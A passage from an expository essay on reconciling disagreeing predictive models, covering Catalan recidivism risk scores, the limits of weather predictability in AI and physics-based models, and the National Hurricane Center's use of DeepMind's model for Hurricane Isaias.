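The rule wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people than a single points system did, but it missed nearly 80 more reoffenders. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how someone weighs a needless restriction against a new crime. RisCanvi's accuracy looks just as good, but only because it predicts that almost nobody will reoffend. Singh and Castillo say their rule succeeds partly because most people don't reoffend. The rule wouldn't suit the coastal town, because always taking the lowest forecast there would mean ignoring model A.

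### One person in many groups

The data don't establish each person's true risk, which makes it harder to decide between the models. For example, a 25-year-old Spanish man leaving a Catalan prison belongs to several groups with different reoffending rates. In Singh and Castillo's data, 50% of people under 30 reoffended, 38% of men did, and 37% of Spanish nationals did. The data don't determine which of these percentages is his risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

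The narrowest group that fits him, one that matches him on all 43 of RisCanvi's features, would usually contain nobody else, so someone has to decide which features to ignore. Even if each feature had only two possible values, there would be nearly nine trillion combinations, and the dataset has only 17,542 releases.

Machine learning still faces this problem, even though a model gives every person a number without anyone choosing a group. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* explains that researchers can check these numbers only by averaging them over groups large enough to have a measurable frequency, and many different models can pass those checks. For example, no record of past weather could show whether every day has a 50% chance of rain or God picked the rainy days at random before time began.

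### Making two models agree

Although the data don't determine the true probabilities, they can still show that a particular model is wrong. The same paper uses this to construct a procedure for reconciling two models. The people running it choose a gap ε that counts as a substantial disagreement and a share α of cases on which they will tolerate one. Then they do the following:

1. Find all the cases where the models' probabilities differ by more than ε. Stop if these make up less than a share α of all cases.
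2. Divide them into the cases where the first model's probability is higher and the cases where the second's is.
3. In each group, compare each model's average prediction with the frequency of the outcome.
4. Find the largest error, counting both the size of the group and the square of the gap. Correct that model by adding the gap to all its predictions in the group.
5. Start again with the corrected model.

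Suppose two models disagree about 200 people in 1,000. The first gives each of them a 70% risk of reoffending, the second gives 40%, and 50% of them reoffend. The first model is off by 20 percentage points and the second by 10, so the procedure lowers the first model's predictions to 50%. Its Brier score for these people falls from 0.29 to 0.25, and its score for all 1,000 falls by 0.008. If ε is 5 percentage points, the models still disagree, so the next round corrects the second model too, raising its predictions to 50%.

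The guarantee has three parts, which hold exactly if the true frequencies are known, apart from a small allowance for rounding already built into the numbers:

- Each correction lowers the corrected model's Brier score by at least αε²/16.
- The procedure stops after at most 16/(αε²) rounds multiplied by the sum of the two original Brier scores.
- At the end, the models differ by more than ε on less than a share α of cases.

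The paper concludes that if two equally accurate models disagree substantially, at least one of them can be improved. The audits don't contradict this, because they compared models of a fixed type, such as points systems. The procedure can produce a model of a different type, with corrections that no points system could express.

In practice, people have to estimate the true frequencies from a sample that neither model was trained on, and they have to agree that the sample represents the cases they care about. The paper calls the amount of data required "remarkably small" because it doesn't grow with the complexity of the models, but it can still be very large. If ε is 10 percentage points, α is 5%, and the parties want 95% confidence that the models will end up disagreeing on less than 10% of cases, the paper's formula gives a sample size of more than 200 million. This is a worst-case figure,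 and far fewer cases might be enough, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

The guarantee also applies to shares of cases, not to any particular case. The paper describes a hypothetical man called Kasey, who is among the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. It argues that because there are few people like Kasey, an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt. This is reasonable for a prison service with thousands of cases, but less so for the town, which has only one case, tonight's storm.

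In the town's invented record, a storm struck on one of the two nights that looked like tonight. If α were small enough, the procedure would move both forecasts for such nights to 50%, but that number would be based on only two nights. If nothing similar had happened before, as with the first storm from the north, there would be no frequency to compare with either forecast until the outcome was known.

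### Reconciliation on real data

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, tested a practical version of this procedure and two other methods. They used four datasets, on income, reoffending (COMPAS), moving house and travel time. For each, they trained many kinds of model and kept the best 25.

Their pairwise reconciliation takes the two models that disagree most and finds which is worse on held-out data where they disagree. It then moves that model's forecasts there partly towards the observed frequency and partly towards the average of all 25 models. In the example above, if the 25 models averaged 60% and both targets had equal weight, the first model would move from 70% to 55% instead of 50%. Some of the resulting agreement therefore comes from moving forecasts towards the shared average, although the method accepts a correction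 only if it improves the model's Brier score on the held-out cases.

Local patching compares each model's predictions with the outcomes of similar people and corrects the predictions if they are usually too high or too low. Outlier correction changes the training data. If someone reoffended although the models gave this a very low probability on average, the method relabels that person as not having reoffended.

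The table gives the change in how often two models differed by more than 5 percentage points, followed by the change in accuracy compared with simply averaging the 25 models:

| Method | Income | COMPAS | Moving house | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local patching | −40%, −0.5% | −19%, −1.8% | −21%, −0.8% | −22%, −4.2% |
| Pairwise reconciliation | −99.7%, +0.3% | −99.8%, −0.7% | −91%, +1.0% | −96%, +2.6% |
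| All three methods | −98.8%, +0.3% | −99.0%, −0.7% | −88%, +0.9% | −96%, +2.4% |

Pairwise reconciliation removed nearly all the disagreement with little or no loss of accuracy. Picking a model at random for each person left the disagreement unchanged and reduced accuracy by between 1% and 4%.

Haghighat and colleagues prefer combinations that include local patching, because these bring predictions closer to the outcomes of similar people. But they measure closeness by the average absolute difference between a prediction and those outcomes, which favours predictions that are too extreme. If 30% of similar people reoffended, a prediction of 30% has an average difference of 0.42, while a prediction of 0% has one of 0.30. Simple majority voting, which also pushes predictions towards 0% or 100%, beat local patching on this measure in all four datasets. The case for adding local patching therefore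 looks weak.

Outlier correction seems riskier. If a model correctly gives each of 100 people a 5% risk, about five of them will reoffend. Relabelling those five as non-reoffenders would train the next model to predict zero risk for the whole group. The models might then agree more closely because the relabelling had removed the evidence that low-risk people sometimes reoffend.

### Whether agreement shows that the models are right

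The results from Catalonia suggest that it doesn't. Since the lowest-score rule flags someone only when all 78 models predict reoffending, its error rates show how often unanimous predictions of reoffending were wrong. The models unanimously predicted that about 750 of the 1,881 people would reoffend, and only about half of those people did.

The models were still of some use, since half is well above the 29% for the whole group. A yes-or-no prediction treats a person with a 50% risk like one with a 95% risk, so the models could agree that someone was over the threshold while that person's outcome remained uncertain. Comparing the models also can't show how much of the remaining uncertainty is chance and how much comes from facts missing from their 43 features.

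Reconciliation has the same limitation. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* says that its procedure guarantees only that the models agree, because it stops once they do, even if they are still far from the true probabilities. Haghighat and colleagues note that reconciling models can't correct a bias they share, because that bias causes no disagreement to detect.

Disagreement may be more useful as a warning. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, use it to decide which predictions a human expert should review. They average the probabilities from several models and measure how far the average is from 50%. Then they subtract the average amount by which the models' predictions change when the input changes slightly, and send cases with low scores to an expert. Models A and B average 42.5%, so their score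 could be at most 0.075, and most thresholds would send tonight's forecast for review. If both had given 95% and barely changed with the input, the score would be close to 0.45 and the forecast would not be reviewed, even if both were wrong.

In tests on language tasks and tabular data, Banerjee and colleagues found that using several models instead of one let substantially fewer errors through and moderately increased the number of cases sent to experts. But they assume that the expert can give the correct answer, which is plausible for one of their tasks, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. An expert reviewing the storm forecast might notice a faulty instrument or know something about northern storms that the models don't account for, but wouldn't know whether the storm would strike.

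## Simulation experiments on the limits of weather prediction

Nobody knows the exact state of the air and sea, and small errors in describing it grow with time. This is partly why an expert can't tell the town whether tonight's storm will strike. Meteorologists use simulations to see how much a slightly different start changes the weather, since they can't rerun the real atmosphere. They have recently begun running these experiments with AI weather models, and the results challenge the usual estimate of how far ahead anyone can forecast.

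### How small errors grow

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but two almost identical starting states end up far apart. While an error is small, it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period:

error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/T),

where T is the doubling time in days. Suppose a forecast is useful until its error reaches some fixed size. If the starting error is ten times smaller, it can double another log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 times before it gets there. Measurements that are ten times better therefore buy 3.3 doubling times. That is a little over three days if errors double daily, and only ten hours if they double every three hours.

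The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz made two claims about error growth that people often confuse. In 1963 he described a simple system of equations in which small errors grow exponentially, as in the formula. Better measurement always helps in such a system, because each tenfold improvement extends the forecast by the same amount of time, but the required precision soon becomes absurdly high.

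In 1969 he argued that the atmosphere is harder to predict than this because it contains motion on many scales. Errors in small features such as clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones, and they spread to larger features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that errors in features 1,000 km across take 8 days to ruin a forecast of the global weather pattern. Errors in 100 km features take 4 days to spread to the 1,000 km ones, errors in 10 km features take 2 days to spread to the 100 km ones, and so on. A forecaster whose errors start in the 100 km features gets 12 days of useful forecasts, and one whose errors start in the 10 km features gets 14. Each further tenfold improvement adds half as much time as the one before, so the total never reaches 16 days.

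*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows other researchers in calling this second claim the "real" butterfly effect. If the claim is correct, then beyond some date no measurement of the starting state can reduce the uncertainty, whether or not we call it aleatoric.

### Where the figure of two weeks comes from

Meteorologists usually put the limit of weather prediction at about two weeks and often credit Lorenz with the figure. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces it instead to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early global simulation. Others extrapolated the two-week limit from that doubling time. At this rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks.

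Other work from the 1960s gave different answers. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* notes that errors doubled every two to three days in Lorenz's 1969 model, but that the model lacked baroclinic instability, the process through which temperature contrasts feed large storms outside the tropics. Lorenz also searched past records for pairs of similar weather patterns to see how quickly they diverged. The record was too short to contain any very close pairs, so he had to assume a formula for how smaller errors would grow. Smagorinsky concluded from other experiments that the limit was at least three weeks.

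Modern estimates mostly come from "perfect twin" experiments, in which researchers run one model twice from nearly identical states and treat one run as the truth. According to Vonich and Hakim, detailed simulations of this kind lose all skill after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2019), who found that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful mid-latitude forecasts to about 15 days. Such forecasts currently last around ten days, and the formula gives the same gain of about five days if errors double every day and a half.

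These figures apply to large features such as pressure systems. Kieu, Cai and Fan (2021) point out in *Detecting chaos in hurricane intensity* that forecasters often can't predict tornadoes or thunderstorms even a few hours ahead. The paper defines the limit of prediction as the time after which a forecast is no better than the usual range of values for the quantity being forecast, so each quantity has its own limit.

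The limit also varies between events of the same kind. In *Hierarchy of Extreme-Event Predictability in Turbulence Revealed by Machine Learning*, Yang, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) studied 211 extreme bursts in a simulated two-dimensional fluid. Most became unpredictable after one to two Lyapunov times (a Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7), but a few remained predictable for more than four. An average limit of two weeks could therefore be a poor guide to how far ahead a particular storm can be predicted.

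### A hindcast that stayed accurate for a month

Vonich and Hakim asked whether any starting state would have let an AI model follow the real weather for longer than two weeks. They used GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind that takes two descriptions of the global atmosphere six hours apart, predicts the next one, and repeats. Their descriptions came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. They searched for better starting states as follows:

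1. Run GraphCast for two days from the ERA5 starting state.
2. Compare the prediction with ERA5 at every six-hour step.
3. Calculate how a small change to each number in the starting state would affect the total error.
4. Adjust all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat the first four steps up to 100 times.
5. Lengthen the run by three days and continue from the adjusted state.

They did this for 732 starting times, two a day throughout 2020, with runs of up to 14 days. For 61 of the dates they extended the runs to 32 days. GraphCast's training data ended in 2015, so it had not been trained on any of this weather.

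At ten days, the average squared error was 86% lower than in ordinary GraphCast forecasts, and the smallest improvement in any case was 77%. In the longer runs, forecasts for day 15 were about as accurate as ordinary forecasts for day 5. Meteorologists often measure skill by the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal weather, and consider a forecast useful while this correlation is above 0.6. The optimised runs stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and still had statistically significant skill at 33 days.

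Vonich and Hakim made these runs, called hindcasts, after the weather had happened. They had fitted the starting states to 32 days of weather, which include almost all of the 33 days. Similarly, someone could wait until tomorrow and adjust model B's starting state until its simulated storm struck the town, but this would not help anyone tonight.

The starting states fitted to 14 days of weather are a slightly better test, because runs from them continued to outperform ordinary forecasts until nearly day 30. But an ordinary forecast started on day 14 would also have some skill for the next week or two. The fitted runs were close to the real weather on day 14, and after that their errors grew much like those of a newly started ordinary forecast.

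The experiment suggests that forecasters would find it very hard to work out the corrections in advance, as they would need to. When Vonich and Hakim added the average of all the corrections to every starting state, the error fell by only 1–2%, because most of each correction was specific to its date. They also found that small errors in GraphCast double about once a day, so over 27 days an error could grow more than a hundred million times. Because of this growth, the optimisation needed higher-precision arithmetic for runs longer than 14 days, and no instrument measures the atmosphere anywhere near that accurately.

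The hindcasts' implications for the atmosphere are less clear. Vonich and Hakim think the most natural explanation is that large-scale weather is predictable for at least a month and that errors in small features affect it only weakly. However, each starting state contains more than ten million numbers, and minute changes to them can alter the simulation weeks later. The optimisation could have adjusted these numbers so that the simulation reproduced the effects of clouds and thunderstorms that the original large-scale weather did not determine.

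They consider the possibility that the optimisation exploits quirks of the network, much as changing a few pixels can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. As evidence against this, they report that the error always settled at a similar minimum, even with ten times as many rounds of adjustment. On average, the corrections also strengthened the tropical circulation, which other researchers have found too weak in ERA5.

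Vonich and Hakim also ran forecasts from the 732 optimised states in Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design, with mixed results. The average error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather was at a slight disadvantage because it could use only part of each optimised state: it takes one description of the atmosphere instead of two and leaves out vertical winds. Still, Vonich and Hakim accept that many of the corrections must have compensated for GraphCast's own errors. Their earlier study of a single heatwave had found similar gains in both models, but the larger sample didn't confirm this. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, cautiously describe the result as predictability beyond two weeks "within AI models".

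### Whether AI weather models have a butterfly effect

Another reason for caution is that AI models may lack the process that Lorenz thought set the limit. In 2023, Selz and Craig reported that tiny errors grow rapidly at first in physics-based simulations but not in Pangu-Weather. In a 2026 follow-up, they found the same problem in AI models with very different designs.

To investigate the cause, Hassanzadeh and colleagues started sets of simulations with errors of different sizes, down to a thousandth of a reference size, and measured how quickly the winds in each set diverged. In ICON, a physics-based weather model, the smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so making them even smaller did little to delay the divergence. In the AI models, errors grew at the same rate whatever their size. The AI models were therefore chaotic in the sense of Lorenz's 1963 paper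 but did not show the effect he described in 1969.

The researchers attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They tested the explanation on a set of equations, also by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones represent small-scale processes. They trained 12 neural networks of the same design on different selections of the data. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. When networks were trained on both kinds of variable at every time step, errors grew rapidly and forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

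This may also explain why AI weather forecasts are so good. A network can learn the average effect of clouds on larger weather systems without simulating individual clouds, so it avoids the fast-growing errors that come with them.

Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. Its developers released four versions that advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version had useful skill for 9.3 days and no butterfly effect. In the one-hour version, small errors grew almost as they do in ICON, but useful skill lasted only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clean than the one with 12 networks, because the one-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day, which gives its own mistakes more chances to build up. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call its error growth only "butterfly-like". The one-hour version produced too much variation at the smallest scales, and, unlike in physics-based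 simulations, errors did not always grow fastest where it was raining.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four AI models that produce an ensemble of forecasts instead of a single one. They compared 50 forecasts from each model with the 50-member physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF. For features 4,000 km across or larger, the spread among each model's forecasts grew realistically. For features of about 400 km, three of the models began with as much spread as the ECMWF ensemble. That spread was already at its maximum, so there was no early growth to observe. The fourth model, NeuralGCM-ENS, began with less than a tenth as much spread and did not catch up.

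Chen and colleagues conclude that AI models are poor at reproducing the rapid early growth of small errors. But their evidence at that scale comes mainly from one model, run near the limit of its resolution, and all the forecasts started on the same day in June 2021.

### How slow error growth hides uncertainty

If errors grow too slowly in a model, its simulated storms stay too close together and its forecasts are overconfident. Suppose forecasters know a storm's position to within 10 km. If errors actually double every 12 hours, the position will be uncertain by 160 km after two days, but a model in which they double every 24 hours would give an uncertainty of only 40 km. Nearly all its simulated storms might hit the same town, and it would put the chance of a hit there close to 100%. A second model with the same fault and a slightly different starting state could send nearly all its storms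 elsewhere and put the chance close to zero. Models A and B could disagree for this reason, and both would then be overconfident.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of three ways to create an ensemble with Pangu-Weather, all of which understated the uncertainty. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that larger starting errors grew at similar rates in AI and physics-based models. Developers can also train a model directly to produce the right amount of spread, and Beucler and colleagues describe the resulting ensembles as well calibrated. A model could therefore give reliable probabilities for ordinary weather even if its small errors grow unrealistically.

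An AI model's lack of a butterfly effect is probably more misleading for someone deciding whether to pay for better instruments. In such a model, every tenfold improvement in measurement appears to extend the forecast by about three days. In physics-based simulations, each further improvement adds less time, so a weather service that relied on the AI model could expect far too much from its new equipment.

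That assumes the physics-based simulations are right about small errors. Vonich and Hakim suggest that the simulations may exaggerate how strongly these errors affect large-scale weather. The experiment by Yang and colleagues gives this some support, because removing the small features from their simulated fluid barely changed how long the extreme bursts remained predictable. But their fluid was two-dimensional and had no clouds, which makes it very different from the atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also warn that the accepted account of error growth relies heavily on simulations with known faults, so an AI model isn't necessarily wrong when its results differ from those of the simulations.

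### The dispute over hurricane intensity

Estimates of how far ahead hurricane intensity, usually measured by a storm's maximum wind speed, can be predicted can depend heavily on the simulation. Kieu and colleagues simulated a single hurricane for 100 days in unchanging surroundings. The storm reached its peak within about nine days and then fluctuated around it. They concluded that the fluctuations were chaotic, with errors doubling every one to five hours, and that intensity forecasts would lose their skill roughly 18–24 hours after a storm reached its peak.

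In *Searching for Chaos in Tropical Cyclone Intensity*, Kieu (2024) found an even shorter limit with the same type of simulation. He trained three kinds of neural network to predict the maximum wind from four measurements of the storm. They did well three minutes ahead, but after about three hours they were no better than always predicting the average. The winds averaged 84 metres per second with a standard deviation of 7.5, so if this limit is right, even a perfect model would usually be wrong by several metres per second beyond that point. Central pressure, another measure of intensity, was predictable for eight or nine hours.

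A network can also fail because its inputs leave out something important. Kieu added the radius of the strongest winds and the warmth of the storm's core, and neither helped. This makes missing information a less likely explanation, but he acknowledges that a different set of variables might change the result.

Other researchers think forecasts have much more room to improve. In *On the Predictability and Error Sources of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Forecasts*, Zhang and Emanuel (2016) introduced errors into a model's starting conditions and compared the results with real-time forecasts from the same model. For the first few days, most of the error came from misjudging the storm's initial intensity. After that, errors in its track and surroundings mattered more. They found that forecasts were appreciably less skillful than they could be, and suggested improving models and observations. *Predictability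 of tropical cyclone intensity* (2016), a case study, similarly found that a storm's main circulation remains predictable for about as long as its large-scale surroundings, and generally for much longer than the thunderstorms inside it.

The two sides disagree less than it appears from their numbers. Kieu says his result doesn't limit real forecasts to a few hours, because forecasters have to predict a storm's whole life and real storms keep moving into new surroundings. Forecasters might be able to predict days ahead that a weak storm will become violent, but not how its winds will fluctuate from hour to hour at the peak. Published estimates of the limit range from three hours to seven days, partly because researchers have measured different things.

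Real forecasts also provide some evidence. *Determining uncertainty*, from the American weather and ocean agency NOAA, reports that errors in official forecasts of Atlantic hurricane intensity one, two and three days ahead fell between 1990 and 2023. Storms are hardest to predict in moderately humid air with moderate wind shear (a change of wind with height), where small differences can determine whether a storm strengthens.

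AI models still have difficulty predicting hurricane intensity, but this isn't good evidence that intensity is chaotic. Beucler and colleagues link the problem to ERA5, which supplies most of the training data and misrepresents hurricane intensity. In their example, a simple statistical correction recovered much of the lost skill, so part of the error was reducible. In The Conversation's *Why AI has trouble predicting hurricane intensity*, Kieu also blames a shortage of detailed data and says the existence of chaos in intensity has "not yet been fully established".

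Simulations can show how errors grow under a particular set of equations, but not whether a real hurricane behaves the same way. Real forecasts can show that a proposed limit is too short if they beat the average for longer than the limit allows. Confirming a limit with real forecasts is much harder, because if they stopped improving, the cause could be chaos, a lack of observations over the open ocean, or a mistake that all the models share.

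## The record of AI hurricane forecasts in use

In October 2026, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) faced a problem like the town's. A storm had formed in the southern Gulf of Mexico, and the models they trusted predicted landfall on different stretches of coast. They had to issue a forecast about three days before anyone could see where the storm would land.

### Hurricane Isaias

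The NHC issued its first advisory on Tuesday 6 October, before the storm was named Isaias. Conventional physics-based models initially forecast that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana. According to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, Google DeepMind's AI model predicted landfall on the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias came ashore on the evening of Friday 9 October near Destin, on the Panhandle, about 260 km east of the mouth of the Mississippi.

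The NHC mostly sided with the AI model. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the official forecast closely matched DeepMind's from the first advisory and predicted that the storm would reach Category 2, while many physics-based models predicted a weaker storm. The NHC's director, Michael Brennan, explained that the physics-based models had been inconsistent and the AI models had proved fairly reliable so far.

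The forecasters did take the western track into account, though. Their initial projections allowed for landfall anywhere from eastern Louisiana to the western Panhandle, according to Mint's *Isaias landfall forecast* (2026). By Thursday they expected landfall near the Florida–Alabama border, about 100 km west of Destin. WLRN's *First hurricane of season threatens northern Gulf Coast* (2026) reports that the storm surge warning still extended west to the mouth of the Mississippi that day.

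Google DeepMind claims that its model forecast Hurricane Isaias's landfall point to within 60 km up to three days ahead. Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026) repeats the claim and cites an analysis by the firm HurriLab, which found that the conventional models predicted landfall more than a day later than it happened and had track errors more than twice the average of the past five years.

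Press accounts differ on how strong Isaias was at landfall. AP's *Isaias makes landfall along the US Gulf Coast*, citing the NHC, gives winds of 105 mph (169 km/h), which is Category 2. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) describes it as striking "as a major storm", and a major hurricane is Category 3 or above. The accounts probably differ because Isaias peaked over the Gulf at Category 3, with winds of 120 mph, and weakened just before it reached land.

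Thursday's official forecast of a minimal Category 1 hurricane at landfall (winds of about 75 mph) was some 30 mph too low. Even so, Brennan said the NHC's intensity forecasts for Isaias were 20–40% more accurate than DeepMind's.

### Why one storm can't rank two models

That last result would mislead anyone who judged the models by Isaias alone. DeepMind's model had the best track and intensity forecasts over the whole 2025 season, according to the NHC ranking that the meteorologist Bryan Norcross reports in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*. But Brennan said that the model did poorly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific, and someone who had followed only that storm might have trusted the wrong models for Isaias.

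Suppose one model's predicted track is closer to the truth than another's for 70% of storms. The worse model still has a 30% chance of being closer on any single storm, but if the storms are independent, it has only about a 6% chance of being closer on most storms in a season of 13. A season is therefore much better evidence than a single storm, although it can still favor the worse model.

The number of storms matters more here than the number of forecasts. The NHC updates its forecast every six hours, so three days of one storm produce twelve forecasts. But if a model is wrong about the winds steering the storm, many of the twelve will probably be wrong for the same reason. Counting them as separate tests would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

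People also tend to hear about a model's successes more than its false alarms. DeepMind's model indicated a week ahead that Isaias might form, but to judge that success we would need to know how often the model indicates storms that never appear. A week before Hurricane Erin formed in August 2025, the model showed both Erin and a second storm that was a false alarm, according to The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review*.

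Erin was the model's first big test, and the model had the best track and intensity forecasts for the first three days. In WLRN's *‘Big leap forward’*, the meteorologist Matt Lanza pointed out that this result was an average over the storm's life and that most other models did well too. Wallace Hogsett of the NHC said forecasters needed a full season of data.

### The 2025 season and after

Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, made a preliminary comparison of forecast errors for the 13 named storms up to the end of October 2025. Five days ahead, DeepMind's forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 165 nautical miles (306 km), compared with 360 nautical miles (667 km) for the GFS, the main American physics-based model.

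This comparison probably exaggerates DeepMind's lead. McNoldy's count left out the European model, which has long been the benchmark, and the GFS performed so badly in 2025 that it puzzled meteorologists (Jacobs 2025, *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*). McNoldy's DeepMind figure is also for the average of many runs, while the GFS figure is presumably for a single run, which usually has a larger error.

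DeepMind's lead is smaller in the NHC's official verification. For forecasts made three days ahead, the average track error was 123 km for DeepMind, 151 km for the NHC's own forecast and 190 km for the European physics-based model, according to Infobae, which cited a specialist outlet's account of the NHC report. The NHC's forecasters had been using DeepMind's model since late June, so their 151 km error already reflects some help from it.

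Average error also depends on how difficult the storms were to forecast. Verifiers account for this by comparing each model with a simple benchmark that uses only a storm's recent motion and the usual behaviour of past storms. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that DeepMind also had the highest track skill on this measure, followed by the official forecast. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, as of 6 September 2026, DeepMind was again outperforming all other publicly available models for track across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific.

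In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* that tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) summarises the main result as an extra day of accuracy, with three-day forecasts as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The 2025 results are stronger evidence because those forecasts were made before anyone knew where the storms would go. Developers testing a model on past storms can make choices that happen to suit those storms, even if they never train on them. NHC staff helped train the model and co-wrote the paper, so they have some stake in it. But there is little room for bias in measuring track error, which is just the distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions.

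This record could have given the forecasters only limited help. The 2025 errors come from an earlier version of Google's model, and by that Tuesday Google had a newer one, WeatherNext 3. The averages also include storms on which all the models roughly agreed. The forecasters needed to know how often DeepMind had been right when its forecast was hundreds of kilometres from those of the physics-based models, and none of these averages shows that. The town has the same problem, because only two of its hundred nights looked like tonight.

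### How forecasters handle a split

Forecasters begin with a model's ensemble of forecasts. If 300 of its 1,000 simulated storms hit a town, they can read this as roughly a 30% chance. DeepMind's system produced 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. The larger number helps with rare outcomes. If an outcome has a 1% chance, there is about a 60% chance that it won't appear in any of 50 runs, but with 1,000 runs it would appear in about ten of them. However, all 1,000 runs share any fault in the model.

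To guard against the faults of a single model, forecasters blend several into a consensus. The NHC's simplest consensus aid for tracks, called TVCN, averages the positions from a group of models. Another, HCCA, first corrects for the models' known biases. NHC discussions from the summer of 2026 show forecasters using these aids in different ways:

- In July, the National Hurricane Center made a track forecast for a depression in the Gulf by blending TVCN with DeepMind's track.
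- For a system approaching Texas and Louisiana in August, the National Hurricane Center stayed very near HCCA, close to the middle of the range of models.
- For a weakening storm called Iselle, also in August, the National Hurricane Center moved its track closest to the average of DeepMind's ensemble.

The NHC added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids in 2026. If a forecaster blends the model's forecast with an aid that already includes it, the model is counted twice. The extra weight might be sensible given the model's record, but it makes the blended forecast a less independent check on the model.

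Forecasters also look at whether a model keeps changing its forecast. Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their tracks or intensities from one run to the next. This is a warning sign because if two successive runs put landfall 300 km apart, at least one must be wrong by 150 km or more.

The opposite inference, that a consistent model is accurate, is weaker. Brennan cited the AI models' greater consistency as a reason for relying on DeepMind for Isaias, but a model that forecast landfall in Louisiana for every storm would be perfectly consistent and usually wrong. WLRN attributes the steadiness of AI tracks to training that rewards avoiding large errors. This training also smooths the tracks, which can hide small wobbles near landfall that move the worst damage by 50 miles or more. Small errors also grow slowly in AI models, as described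 in the previous section, which may make their runs look steadier than the atmosphere is.

AI forecasts can change quickly too. Local 10's *African wave train gains steam as forecast models shift* (2026) reports that in August 2026, within about a day, AI models switched from favouring one Atlantic weather system to favouring another behind it. ClickOrlando's *The future of forecasting AI emerges as top hurricane model in 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 verification found the official forecast to be the most consistent from run to run. Brennan said human forecasters deliberately keep it consistent because people have to act on it.

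### When the average is a place the storm won't go

Averaging two forecast tracks can produce a landfall that neither model predicts. Suppose a storm is approaching a straight coast. If a passing trough of low pressure turns the storm, it will land in the east. Otherwise, it will land 300 km further west. One model predicts the turn and the other doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The average track reaches the coast halfway between the two places, 150 km from where the storm will land in either case.

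| Forecast landfall | Miss if the storm goes west | Miss if it goes east | Average miss | Average squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 0 km | 300 km | 150 km | 45,000 km² |
| East | 300 km | 0 km | 150 km | 45,000 km² |
| Halfway | 150 km | 150 km | 150 km | 22,500 km² |

The halfway forecast is always wrong by 150 km, yet its average miss is no worse than the other forecasts', and it has half their mean squared error. It could therefore score respectably in a verification table without ever identifying the right town. If the eastern landfall were 80% likely, forecasting it outright would give an average miss of 60 km. Weighting the two positions by their probabilities would place the forecast 60 km west of the eastern landfall and raise the average miss to 96 km.

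It is better to average the models' probabilities than their positions. Suppose each of two models gives an 80% chance of a strike to the town at the end of its own track and almost no chance to anywhere else. With equal weights, the average is about 40% for each of those towns and close to zero for the town midway between them. If forecasters averaged the positions instead, people in the middle town would be alarmed and people in the other two would be reassured.

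Averaging positions works well when models make different mistakes about the same scenario. If one model puts landfall 100 km too far west and another puts it 80 km too far east, the average is only 10 km too far west. When two models have typical errors of 100 km and those errors are unrelated, the typical error of their average is about 71 km. The error of the averaged position can't exceed the mean of the two models' errors, but it can easily exceed the better model's error.

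The gain shrinks when models make the same errors. Norcross told the South Florida Sun Sentinel (2026) that DeepMind's model and most other AI weather models start from the European centre's estimate of the current weather. If that estimate is wrong about a steering wind, several AI models may miss in the same direction.

For Isaias, a plain average of the Louisiana and Panhandle tracks would have ended on the Alabama coast, roughly 130 km west of Destin. That would have been more accurate than the physics-based models but less accurate than DeepMind. The average would also have been late, because the physics-based models had the storm arriving more than a day after it did. The NHC avoided both errors by following DeepMind, but it would have done badly if the Louisiana track had been right. Decision theory addresses how heavily to rely on one forecast when forecasts disagree.

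### Whether the split came from error or chance

Some of the evidence suggests that better modelling could have fixed the conventional models' errors on Isaias. Their forecasts were late and too far west, while DeepMind's model apparently forecast the storm correctly three days ahead. It probably started from much the same estimate of the weather as the European physics-based model, so most of the difference between their forecasts seems to have come from how they calculated what would happen next.

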